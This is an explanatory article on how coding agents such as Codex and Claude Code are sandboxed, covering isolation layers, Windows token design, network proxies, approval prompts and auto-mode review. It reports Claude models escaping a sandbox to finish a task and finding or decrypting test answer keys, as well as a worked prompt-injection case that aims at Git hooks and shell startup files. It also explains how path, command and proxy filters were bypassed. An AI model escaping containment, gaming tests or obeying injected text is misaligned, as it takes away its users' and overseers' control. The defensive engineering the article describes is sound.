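# Sandboxing, secrets and cryptographic functions in AI agents

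## What happens when an AI agent calls a system function

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software that can read and write files, start programs, open network connections, and encrypt or sign data. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run on a programmer's own computer, where they edit source code and then run it. An agent that can do this can also delete the wrong directory or send a password to a stranger. Engineers limit the harm by running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an execution environment with limits enforced from outside, whatever the code in it tries to do. They also reduce the agent's permissions and keep secrets (passwords, private keys and other values that give their holder access or authority) where the agent cannot read them. Operating-system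 designers worked out most of the ideas behind these measures in the 1970s and 1980s, for computers that many people shared.

### From a line of text to a running program

Suppose a programmer types "run the tests" into a coding agent. The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model. The harness sends the model this message along with standing instructions, a note about the current directory and a list of available tools. The model cannot execute anything itself. It returns text, which can include a tool call that gives a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The harness then runs the tool, although some tools, such as web search, run on a server operated by the model's maker. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives a description of each tool and the results of its calls, but not the code that carries them out.

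*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that Codex offers the model a tool named "shell", which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. For a JavaScript project, the model might fill in `npm test` and the project's folder. The harness reads the request and starts a new process (a running program). Without any involvement from the model, the test runner then opens files, starts more processes and perhaps connects to a database. For each of these steps it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. When the tests finish, the harness adds their output to the conversation and queries the model again. The model may return another tool call, such as one to open the source of a failing test, or end the turn with a message to the programmer. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

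A check can go at any point on this route, but how much information it has depends on the point. The earliest point is the list of tools, because a harness that offers no shell tool will never run a shell command. The next is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. This helps, but Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that it can't support a firm guarantee. If a model correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can systematically search for the 1% of cases where it fails.

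The harness can also check a request before running it, either by comparing the command with an allowlist (a list of permitted commands, with all others refused) or by asking the user for approval. But the command alone may not show what will run. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's files define as the tests, and the agent may have already rewritten those files.

Many designs therefore add a second check at a lower level. The harness starts the process with reduced permissions, and the kernel then checks each system call made by the test runner or its descendant processes. The kernel can identify the file or network address involved but not the purpose of the call, so it cannot distinguish a test reading a configuration file it needs from malicious code stealing the file's contents. A proxy outside the sandbox can filter egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. The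 harness can also scan the output for planted instructions before passing it to the model.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare an AI agent to an operating system in which the model is an untrusted user, tools are system calls, and the harness is the kernel that decides which calls to allow. The harness is the weak point because a real kernel runs at a higher privilege level than the programs it controls, so they cannot simply rewrite it. In all four general-purpose agents that Pirch and colleagues examined (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), the code controlling file access ran at the same privilege level as the code processing input. They also describe how a malicious add-on could replace a trusted tool with its own version, so that the harness would approve a familiar name but start the wrong program.

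### Why an agent has its user's permissions

On Linux every process carries numbers that identify a user and that user's groups, and the kernel consults these numbers to decide which files the process may open. A process that starts another passes on copies of them, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. So when a programmer logs in and starts an agent, the harness runs under the programmer's number, and so do the shell, the test runner and anything the tests start. Windows gets the same result by other means. Every process that runs for a user holds a copy of a record of that user's identity and privileges, as Microsoft documents. (Windows calls the record an access token; it has nothing to do with the strings of that name that web services accept as proof of permission.)

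The kernel therefore has no basis for treating the agent's test run differently from the programmer's text editor. If the programmer can read the private keys in the home directory and delete the family photographs, so can any test. Both systems provide ways to start a process with less access. Windows, for example, has a function that creates a restricted copy of the record with some privileges removed. But unless somebody chooses to use such a function, the new process inherits all of its parent's access.

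In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* proposed least privilege as a design rule. Under this rule, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit after something goes wrong.

They paired it with a principle they called fail-safe defaults, which means refusing any access that hasn't been explicitly granted. They argued that mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice, because somebody soon complains when something legitimate is blocked, whereas nobody notices in normal use when a list of forbidden things lets through something it should have blocked.

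Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Agent products often fall short of it. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, have to enforce their own limits. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent its own small virtual machine, but Docker's *Isolation layers* states that MCP servers the user registers locally run on the host, outside that machine.

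Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions in advance, but an agent's task isn't known until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right permissions would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent has already read text that strangers wrote. If the user asks the agent to "run the tests", a sensible guess would be to let it read the project and write to its build folder, without access to the network or the rest of the home directory. But that guess would break some test suites, because they need the network.

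### Misuse, error and injected instructions

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorted the risks of agents by where the harm starts. It can start with a user who intends harm, who only wants to get past an annoying check, or who tells the agent to run a destructive command without understanding what it does.

The model itself can also cause harm by doing something that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. More capable models misread situations less often, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction, including ones that nobody thought to forbid. Greater capability therefore does not reliably lower this risk.

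Outsiders, the remaining source, may attack the harness or the proxy as they would any other software, or they may use prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or message that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Training makes injections less likely to succeed but doesn't stop them all. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a complete fix is unlikely because agents are supposed to pick up instructions from what they read. For example, tool documentation is meant to change an agent's behaviour, and an agent summarising one issue may rightly decide to read another that the first depends on. Web browsers handle a comparable problem,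 code that arrives from other sites, by tracking where each script came from and confining it, but agents mostly lack a dependable way to do either.

A model that follows its user faithfully offers some protection against outsiders but none against a malicious user. A limit in the environment works the same way regardless of who or what causes the problem. Anthropic points out that a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from there, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected workaround.

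### The confused deputy

Prompt injection has a precedent much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler recorded statistics about the use of language features in a SYSX file, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

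Hardy insists that the code was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the staff added the licence, which gave the compiler a second source of authority besides the user who ran it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. The obvious fixes would fail, because a check for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and a ban on the whole directory would block people entitled to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

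Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Under this scheme, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes to the file that the capability names. A user with no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

An agent that reads a web page and then sends email is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. It holds the user's authority, and some of the text it acts on comes from elsewhere. The compiler handled the statistics and the debugging output in separate code, so its developers could have attached a different authority to each. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied lack this separation because they put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. Capabilities can still restrict what such an agent reaches, but they can determine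 whose request it is serving only if the harness has tracked where each instruction came from.

### The confinement problem

The Tymshare user destroyed data, whereas *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) deals with data leaking out. Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential input. The customer would have a wrong answer as evidence if the program computed incorrectly, but would generally see no sign that it had passed the input to its owner.

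Lampson then listed ways the program could do that. It could write to a file that the owner can read, or send a message to one of the owner's processes. It could encode the data in the bill for its services. It could open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same files. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that a program running alongside it could read the message from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, because its designers never meant it to carry information.

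A program that calls no other program cannot leak data, but it also cannot do much. Lampson's workable rule is that any program that a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. When an agent runs tests, the limits on the shell must therefore also apply to the test runner and every process the tests start. Anything outside these limits, such as the kernel or a proxy, must be trustworthy. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every leakage channel in even a moderately complex system. An easier goal, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to cap how much data a covert channel can carry.

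### Kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host, the computer they run on, the code inside can reach. An operating-system policy is a set of rules that the host's kernel enforces to block a process from using certain files, connections or system calls. A container is an isolated group of processes that runs on the host's kernel but has its own view of files, process numbers and the network. gVisor is an ordinary program that acts as the kernel for the code inside it. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

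| Isolation | What the code shares with the host | What must fail before code gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system policy | The kernel, the user's account, and every file and connection the policy leaves open | The policy, if a rule is too loose, or the host kernel, through one exploitable bug in a permitted system call |
| Container | The kernel | The host kernel, or the configuration, for example if the container can give orders to the host's container software |
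| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The hardware, and a small set of host system calls that gVisor makes itself | gVisor's kernel and the host kernel, both |
| MicroVM | The hardware, the program that runs the virtual machine, and the host kernel behind it | The program that runs the virtual machine, or the host's virtualisation code; a bug in the inner kernel is not enough |
| Separate machine | Only a network connection and the data that crosses it | A service on the user's side that the machine can reach, or protection of a credential stored on the machine |

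The weakness of the first two rows is the shared kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needs 224 to run without problems. Blocking more calls protects more of the kernel but can break software. Firecracker, the microVM program that Amazon built for its cloud services, instead gives the code its own full kernel and moves the security boundary to something much smaller. It has about 50,000 lines of code, against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the standard program for running virtual machines. It adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine and starts running the user's code in under 125 milliseconds.

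gVisor takes a different route to a second kernel. When a process inside it requests its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in a table of its own, and the host kernel receives no call. An attacker would have to exploit gVisor and Linux together, gVisor states, and the two share no code. The table runs roughly from less separation to more, but it is not a strict ranking of safety. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself, since much depends on how complicated the code is that imitates disks and network cards for the virtual machine. Side channels in the processor, which are relatives of Lampson's covert channels, can cut across these software boundaries.

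The right-hand column also assumes that nobody has deliberately given the agent access to the host, but coding agents usually have some. Docker Sandboxes can give the agent write access to the programmer's project folder. That folder may hold build files and Git hooks, which are small scripts that the version-control program Git runs when the programmer commits or pushes changes. A script that the agent writes there will run later on the host with all the programmer's permissions, even though the isolation has not failed. Git's usual listing of changes does not show hooks. Docker advises users to review the files as they would a contribution from a stranger, and offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy.

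Running an agent's code on a separate machine removes the shared folder but shifts risk to the machine's operator. Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's own servers. The code can't reach the files on the user's computer, but Anthropic has to protect its infrastructure, and its customers from each other.

### Cryptographic operations and secret keys

Cryptographic primitives are the basic operations from which security software builds everything else.

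Hashing turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same value, or recover an unpredictable input from its value. Hashing needs no key. Saltzer and Schroeder already described systems that stored passwords only after such a "hard-to-invert transformation".

Random-number generation produces unpredictable values, which programs use to make keys, among other things. The caller supplies no key, but the generator's internal state must stay secret.

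Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt data with a published key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it.

Signing combines a message with a secret private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key, which need not be secret, can verify that the private key's holder signed that exact message.

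A sandbox treats hashing and encryption like any other arithmetic. gVisor, for example, intercepts system calls and certain memory faults but otherwise lets code use the processor freely. A sandbox therefore cannot prevent an agent from encrypting data, but it can block access to the key, to the files the agent would read, or to the place where the result would go. An agent can sometimes use a key it cannot read. In Docker Sandboxes, the private keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, stay on the host, but by default any process in the sandbox can request a signature made with them.

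## How Codex and Claude Code confine shell commands

Codex and Claude Code both use operating-system policies to confine shell commands on the programmer's own computer. By default, a command run by Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, but it can write only in the workspace and can't make network connections. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the workspace is the folder where the user started Codex and temporary folders such as `/tmp`.

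The read rule is broad because development tools load libraries and settings from all over the disk. The network rule reduces some of the risk this creates, since a command that reads a password still needs a way to send it out.

macOS and Linux have tools that can enforce such rules on a process and everything it starts. Windows had nothing suitable when David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access with no restrictions. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the sandbox that OpenAI built to replace that choice.

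### Why the existing Windows tools did not fit

OpenAI first looked at AppContainer, the sandbox that Windows provides for apps. It enforces a real boundary, but only for apps that can list in advance what they need to access. Codex cannot, because a session may start a shell, Git, Python, a package manager and whatever build tools the project uses.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It isolates code more strongly than AppContainer and runs far more software. However, Codex has to work on the user's actual files with the tools already installed on their machine, so Windows Sandbox would need its own setup and a bridge to the host. Windows Home also doesn't include it.

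The last candidate was integrity levels. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high integrity, and a process cannot write to a file with a higher label than its own, even if the file's permissions would otherwise allow it. OpenAI could have run commands at the low level and relabelled the workspace as low without administrator rights. But then every other low-integrity process, the least trusted kind on the computer, could also have written to the workspace.

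### Two checks on every write

OpenAI instead combined several smaller Windows features. Windows identifies each user, group and login session by a security identifier, or SID. Every file and folder has an access control list, which records what each SID may do with it. Codex creates a SID called `sandbox-write` that belongs to no real user. It adds this SID to the access control lists of the workspace and any other folders the user has chosen, with permission to write, execute and delete there.

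Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token, a special version of the identity record that every Windows process carries. Windows lets the command write to a location only if both the account running it and at least one SID on a list attached to the token have permission to write there. The list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users.

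Suppose Ana runs Codex in a folder called `shop`. A command that saves a file in `shop` passes both checks, because both Ana and `sandbox-write` may write there. A command that tries to overwrite her photos passes the account check but fails the list check, because the photo folder grants no permissions to the listed SIDs. A command can still read the photos, because reading requires only the account check.

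Because Everyone is on the list, a sandboxed command can also write to any folder elsewhere on the disk that lets all users write to it. Codex warns the user when it finds such folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* recommends removing the overly broad permission where possible.

Codex explicitly denies `sandbox-write` access to the workspace's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders. The `.git` folder holds the project's history, Git settings and hooks, which are scripts that can later run outside the sandbox. The other two can hold settings and instructions for agents, so a command that rewrote them might loosen the limits on a later session.

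This design changes permissions on the user's real disk, which can take a long time in a large workspace. Changing the rules later may require repeating much of that work.

### From an advisory network block to a firewall rule

The first version had to work without administrator rights, so it couldn't use Windows Firewall. Codex instead tried to block the network through environment variables, which are named settings that a process normally inherits from its parent. It set the variables that direct programs' web traffic through a proxy to a local address where nothing was listening. It set another variable to make Git's connections over SSH fail immediately, and placed dummy versions of the SSH tools where the shell would find them before the real ones.

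Most ordinary developer tools then failed to connect, and the user could decide whether to allow the operation. But Windows did not enforce the block, so a program that ignored the variables and opened its own connection got through. Malicious code could do this deliberately, and many harmless programs did it because of how they were written. Wiesen calls the block "advisory" and considered it too weak to keep as the main design.

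Windows Firewall could enforce a real block, but none of its rules could single out the commands that Codex had started. Its rules cannot match the extra SIDs on a restricted token. A rule for `codex.exe` would not cover Git or Python, while a rule for `python.exe` would also block Python programs that Ana ran herself. A rule for Ana's account would block all her other software too. Blocking particular ports or addresses would not help either, because OpenAI wanted to block all outbound access for one group of processes.

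The solution was to run the commands under a different account. The second version, which OpenAI calls the elevated sandbox, creates two local Windows users named `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the offline user, whichever program sends it, so a program can no longer get around the network block by ignoring environment variables. Codex still uses a write-restricted token, but the token now belongs to a sandbox user instead of Ana.

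Creating the accounts and the firewall rule requires administrator approval during setup. Windows users cannot normally read each other's profile folders, so the setup program gives the sandbox users read access to Ana's profile and to common system and program folders. It also encrypts the sandbox users' login credentials and stores them where those users cannot read them. Otherwise, a command running as the offline user might be able to log in as the online user.

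OpenAI has kept the first version, called the unelevated sandbox, as a fallback for company computers that don't allow new local accounts or firewall changes. Codex can switch to it when the stronger setup fails, so two people using the same version of Codex on Windows may have quite different protection against network access.

### The four programs and their inherited limits

The Windows design divides the work among four programs:

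1. `codex.exe` is the harness. It runs as Ana, without administrator rights.
2. `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe` creates the sandbox users, permissions and firewall rule. It asks for administrator rights when it needs them, and doesn't have to run for every command.
3. `codex-command-runner.exe` runs as a sandbox user and prepares the restricted token.
4. The requested command, such as a test runner, runs with that token.

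Codex needs the command runner because of a Windows privilege rule. `codex.exe` could log in as a sandbox user and create a restricted token, but it could not reliably start a program with that token while running as Ana. It now starts the command runner as the sandbox user, without the extra restriction. The runner then makes a restricted version of its own token and uses it to start the command.

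Any program that the command starts normally inherits this token. It is therefore subject to the same write checks and runs under the same account, so the firewall rule also applies to it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms that Git, package managers and test runners inherit these limits. To gain more access, a command would need a flaw in the sandbox, another account's credentials, or a program outside the sandbox that carries out its requests.

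Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of a more direct route, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June. Developers specify which files and network domains an agent may use, and Windows enforces the policy. One form of MXC isolates a process, while another gives the agent its own login session and account. OpenAI is one of Microsoft's partners in the project. Navigara's listing of OpenAI's public code changes includes an August 2026 change that lets users select MXC as the sandbox for Codex.

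### Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux

On macOS, Codex runs each command under Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. Codex generates a policy file for the chosen mode, and the kernel applies that policy to the command and its descendant processes. If the user changes modes, Codex can generate a different policy without changing permissions on the disk.

On Linux, Codex mainly uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the file system. In that view, Codex first makes the whole disk read-only, then makes the workspace writable, and finally makes the protected folders inside the workspace read-only again. This doesn't change other programs' access to the disk.

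Codex combines this with seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls, and uses it to block network access. It also sets a flag that prevents the command from gaining extra privileges by starting a program such as `sudo`. An older fallback uses Landlock, which lets a process permanently give up some of its access to files. Child processes also inherit Landlock and seccomp restrictions.

Some versions of Ubuntu block a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs, so an administrator must load an extra security profile to allow it. The sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container. OpenAI then advises configuring the container itself to provide the isolation and turning off the inner sandbox.

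### Claude Code's sandboxed shell and network proxy

Like Codex, Claude Code confines shell commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced this sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer but write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds.

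Claude Code's sandbox, unlike Codex's, is off until the user turns it on. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, but users can get one by running it in WSL2, the Windows feature that runs Linux. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the user or an administrator has set it to exit instead. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, because commands get more access when the sandbox fails.

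Claude Code's network rule is more flexible than Codex's default. Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against an allowlist, which starts empty. When a command requests a host that isn't on the list, Claude Code holds the connection until the user or, in one mode, a second model decides whether to allow it.

Claude Code directs programs to its proxy through the same kind of environment variables that Codex used in its first Windows version, but a program cannot bypass Claude Code's proxy by ignoring them. On Linux, the command has its own network environment with no outside connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections to anything except the proxy. Most database drivers and the plain `ssh` command don't use the proxy, so they cannot connect even to a host on the allowlist.

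Anthropic explains that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without a network limit, malicious code could send out the user's SSH keys. Without a file limit, it could alter other software on the computer and use that software to reach the network. Even with both limits, data can leave through an address the user has allowed.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Documentation that Anthropic maintained as of October 2026 lists several tools and processes outside it:

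| Outside the shell sandbox | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Built-in tools such as Read, Edit, Write, WebFetch and WebSearch | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Local MCP servers, Claude Code's own hooks, language servers and helper commands | They run with the user's full access |
| Shell commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox, or that Claude retries outside it | Claude Code's permission rules, which may ask the user |
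| Commands that the user types at Claude Code's shell prompt | Usually only the user's normal permissions |
| Computer use, in which Claude controls the screen | A permission prompt for each application |

Users can easily misjudge these boundaries. Blocking a file in the sandbox settings stops shell commands such as `cat` from reading it, but not the Read tool. Likewise, the sandbox's list of permitted domains does not restrict WebFetch.

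Excluding commands from the sandbox can also be risky. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so a user might let `docker compose` commands run outside it. Those commands follow a configuration file in the project, which Claude can edit from inside the sandbox. Claude could therefore add instructions to the file and have Docker carry them out with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

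### A worked example: installing a package and editing a project

Suppose Ana uses Linux and asks an agent to improve how her `shop` project displays dates. The agent installs a package and edits the source code. It then follows a prompt injection in one of the package's files and tries to change a Git hook and Ana's shell profile.

The agent starts with `npm install`. Under Codex's defaults, the download fails because the command has no network access, and Codex asks Ana for approval. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the proxy holds the connection until Ana allows access to the package registry. npm can write the downloaded files to the project folder, but it may also need to write to a cache in her home folder, which neither sandbox allows by default.

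Packages can include scripts that npm runs during installation. When npm is sandboxed, these scripts inherit its limits, so a malicious one cannot change files elsewhere in Ana's home folder. If Ana lets the entire installation run outside the sandbox, the scripts run with her full permissions.

Next, the agent edits a source file. Both sandboxes allow this because the file is in the workspace. If Claude Code uses its Edit tool instead of a shell command, its permission rules apply. None of these controls can detect whether the new code is harmful. If Ana later runs the code from her own terminal, it has all her access.

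The injected instruction then leads the agent to run a shell command that changes a Git hook. Codex's sandbox stops the write because everything in `.git` is read-only. This also prevents ordinary commits inside the sandbox, since Git records them in that folder. Claude Code protects the hooks and configuration inside `.git` but leaves the files needed for a commit writable.

Finally, the agent tries to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs when Ana opens a terminal. Both sandboxes block this because her home folder is outside the workspace. If she had started the agent in her home folder, the general write rule would not block the change. Claude Code separately protects shell startup files in the working folder, but Codex's documented list of protected folders does not cover them. Codex reduces this risk by recommending read-only mode for folders without version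 control, which include most home folders.

None of these rules stops a command from reading Ana's cloud credentials or the source code of an unrelated project. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default read access includes credential files and that users must list the ones they want to protect. Codex makes an exception on Windows for the folder containing SSH keys. According to *Commit Graph*, a log of changes to the Codex code, OpenAI stopped giving the sandbox users access to that folder in February 2026 because the SSH software reported a problem when other users could read the keys.

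Data that a command reads can also leave Ana's computer despite the network block. The command's output goes to the model, which runs on its maker's servers. The agent could then pass a secret in that output to a web tool or an MCP server outside the sandbox.

### File tools that check paths themselves

The shell sandboxes rely on the kernel to check access when a process opens a file. A tool outside the sandbox may instead check the path in its own code and then open the file with the user's full permissions. A mistake in that code can let the tool open files it should not, since no sandbox blocks the access.

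This happened in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server, a reference program that lets an agent work with files in selected folders. Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, reported two flaws in March 2025. Anthropic released a fix on 1 July.

Beber's *EscapeRoute* explains that the server checked only whether a requested path began with the text of an allowed path. If Ana had allowed `/home/ana/shop`, the server would also have accepted `/home/ana/shop-backup`, a separate folder. A correct check must compare complete folder names.

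The other flaw involved symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to other files or folders. The server correctly detected when a link's target was outside the allowed folders and raised an error to refuse the request. But the code that caught this error also handled requests to create new files, so it checked only the folder containing the link. If that folder was allowed, the server approved the request.

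An attacker who could place a suitable link could therefore read or change any file available to the server. Beber showed that the attacker could use this to run code on the computer. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the problem's severity at 7.3 out of 10.

A kernel-enforced limit avoids both mistakes because it applies to the actual file. On Windows, the permissions belong to the file, so reaching it through a link doesn't change them. On Linux, bubblewrap makes the target read-only whichever path leads to it. The software that sets up these limits still has to choose the right files. If a link replaces one of Claude Code's protected settings files, Claude Code doesn't protect the link's target until the next command.

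Other filters have also wrongly checked a name instead of what it refers to. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy accepted an allowed hostname and connected to any address it resolved to, including addresses on the user's own machine. It now normally refuses such local addresses unless the user has permitted them.

Command filters are particularly easy to get wrong because many different commands can have the same effect. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a system that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands found on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had weaknesses, depending on the type of bypass.

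### Files that change between check and use

A correct check can become outdated before the tool acts on it. Suppose a tool confirms that a path leads to a file in Ana's project, and another process then replaces that file with a link to her private keys. If the tool opens the path without checking again, it reads the keys. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. A safer method is to open the file once, check the opened file, and keep using it even if the path later points elsewhere.

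The interval between checking something and acting on it can be much longer when an agent does each in a separate tool call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. In 56 of them, the correct sequence of tool calls relied on information that could change before the agent used it.

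In the messaging environment, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two calls while the model processed the result and generated its next action. Combining the calls into a single tool reduced this to 0.07 seconds, but another program could still make a change in that time.

Lilienthal and Hong also rewrote users' requests to discourage risky sequences and built an automatic detector, which caught at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences. Together, the three measures reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. These figures count opportunities for a fault, not successful attacks.

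Claude Code has had related problems with the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a project. Rashidi describes a flaw in versions before 1.0.111 that could let a project's code run before the user accepted the prompt. Another flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, could send the user's API keys to an attacker before the user answered.

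## Approval of actions outside the sandbox by users and reviewer models

Agents regularly need to do something that their sandbox forbids. Ana's agent, for instance, could not install a package without network access. The harness can refuse such a request, ask the user, or ask a second model to decide. Refusing is safest, but the task may then fail. Asking Ana takes her time and depends on her paying attention, and a second model also makes mistakes.

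### Codex's approval policies

Codex users choose a response by setting an approval policy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes four:

- `on-request`: Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. This is the usual setting.
- `untrusted`: Codex also asks before running any command outside a small set of known-safe read operations.
- `never`: Codex doesn't ask. If the sandbox forbids something, Codex does what it can without it.
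- `granular`: The user keeps some kinds of prompt, and Codex automatically rejects the other kinds of request.

These policies don't change the sandbox. With `never` and a read-only sandbox, Codex can only read files, which suits an automated job with no one available to approve requests. With `never` and full access, Codex runs without a sandbox or approval prompts. Requests go to the user by default, but a separate setting can send them to Auto-review, a second model, instead.

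In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it sets up Codex for its own staff. Staff can use the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes but not full access, and Auto-review handles requests to exceed the sandbox's limits. The network policy allows expected sites, blocks others such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A few harmless commands, such as one that lists proposed code changes on GitHub, can run outside the sandbox without review. Staff cannot override settings that administrators make mandatory.

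OpenAI also logs prompts, approval decisions and tool results. When security software raises an alert about Codex, a separate AI agent uses these logs to work out what the user had asked for, then passes its analysis to the security team.

### What approval rates show about attention

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because a careful user would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, but people can reject a plan for many reasons besides safety.

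In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

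The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, but that doesn't explain the decline within sessions.

Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer approval prompts with the sandbox. Commands that once needed approval now run without it, so their safety depends on the sandbox's limits. The 84% figure doesn't measure harm or show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

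Frequent prompts can lead users to weaken the controls. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command for a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had similar Python rules.

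In July, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often in full access mode, without a sandbox or Auto-review, when the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except very broad ones such as those for all Python commands. It then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

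The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's tool calls, except simple lookups. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it doesn't receive Claude's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to the wrong decision. It doesn't receive tool outputs either, because they may contain prompt injections. A separate check scans those outputs and warns Claude about suspicious text.

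This leaves the classifier with less information. If Ana says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by having Claude Code itself check for uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and pass the result to the classifier.

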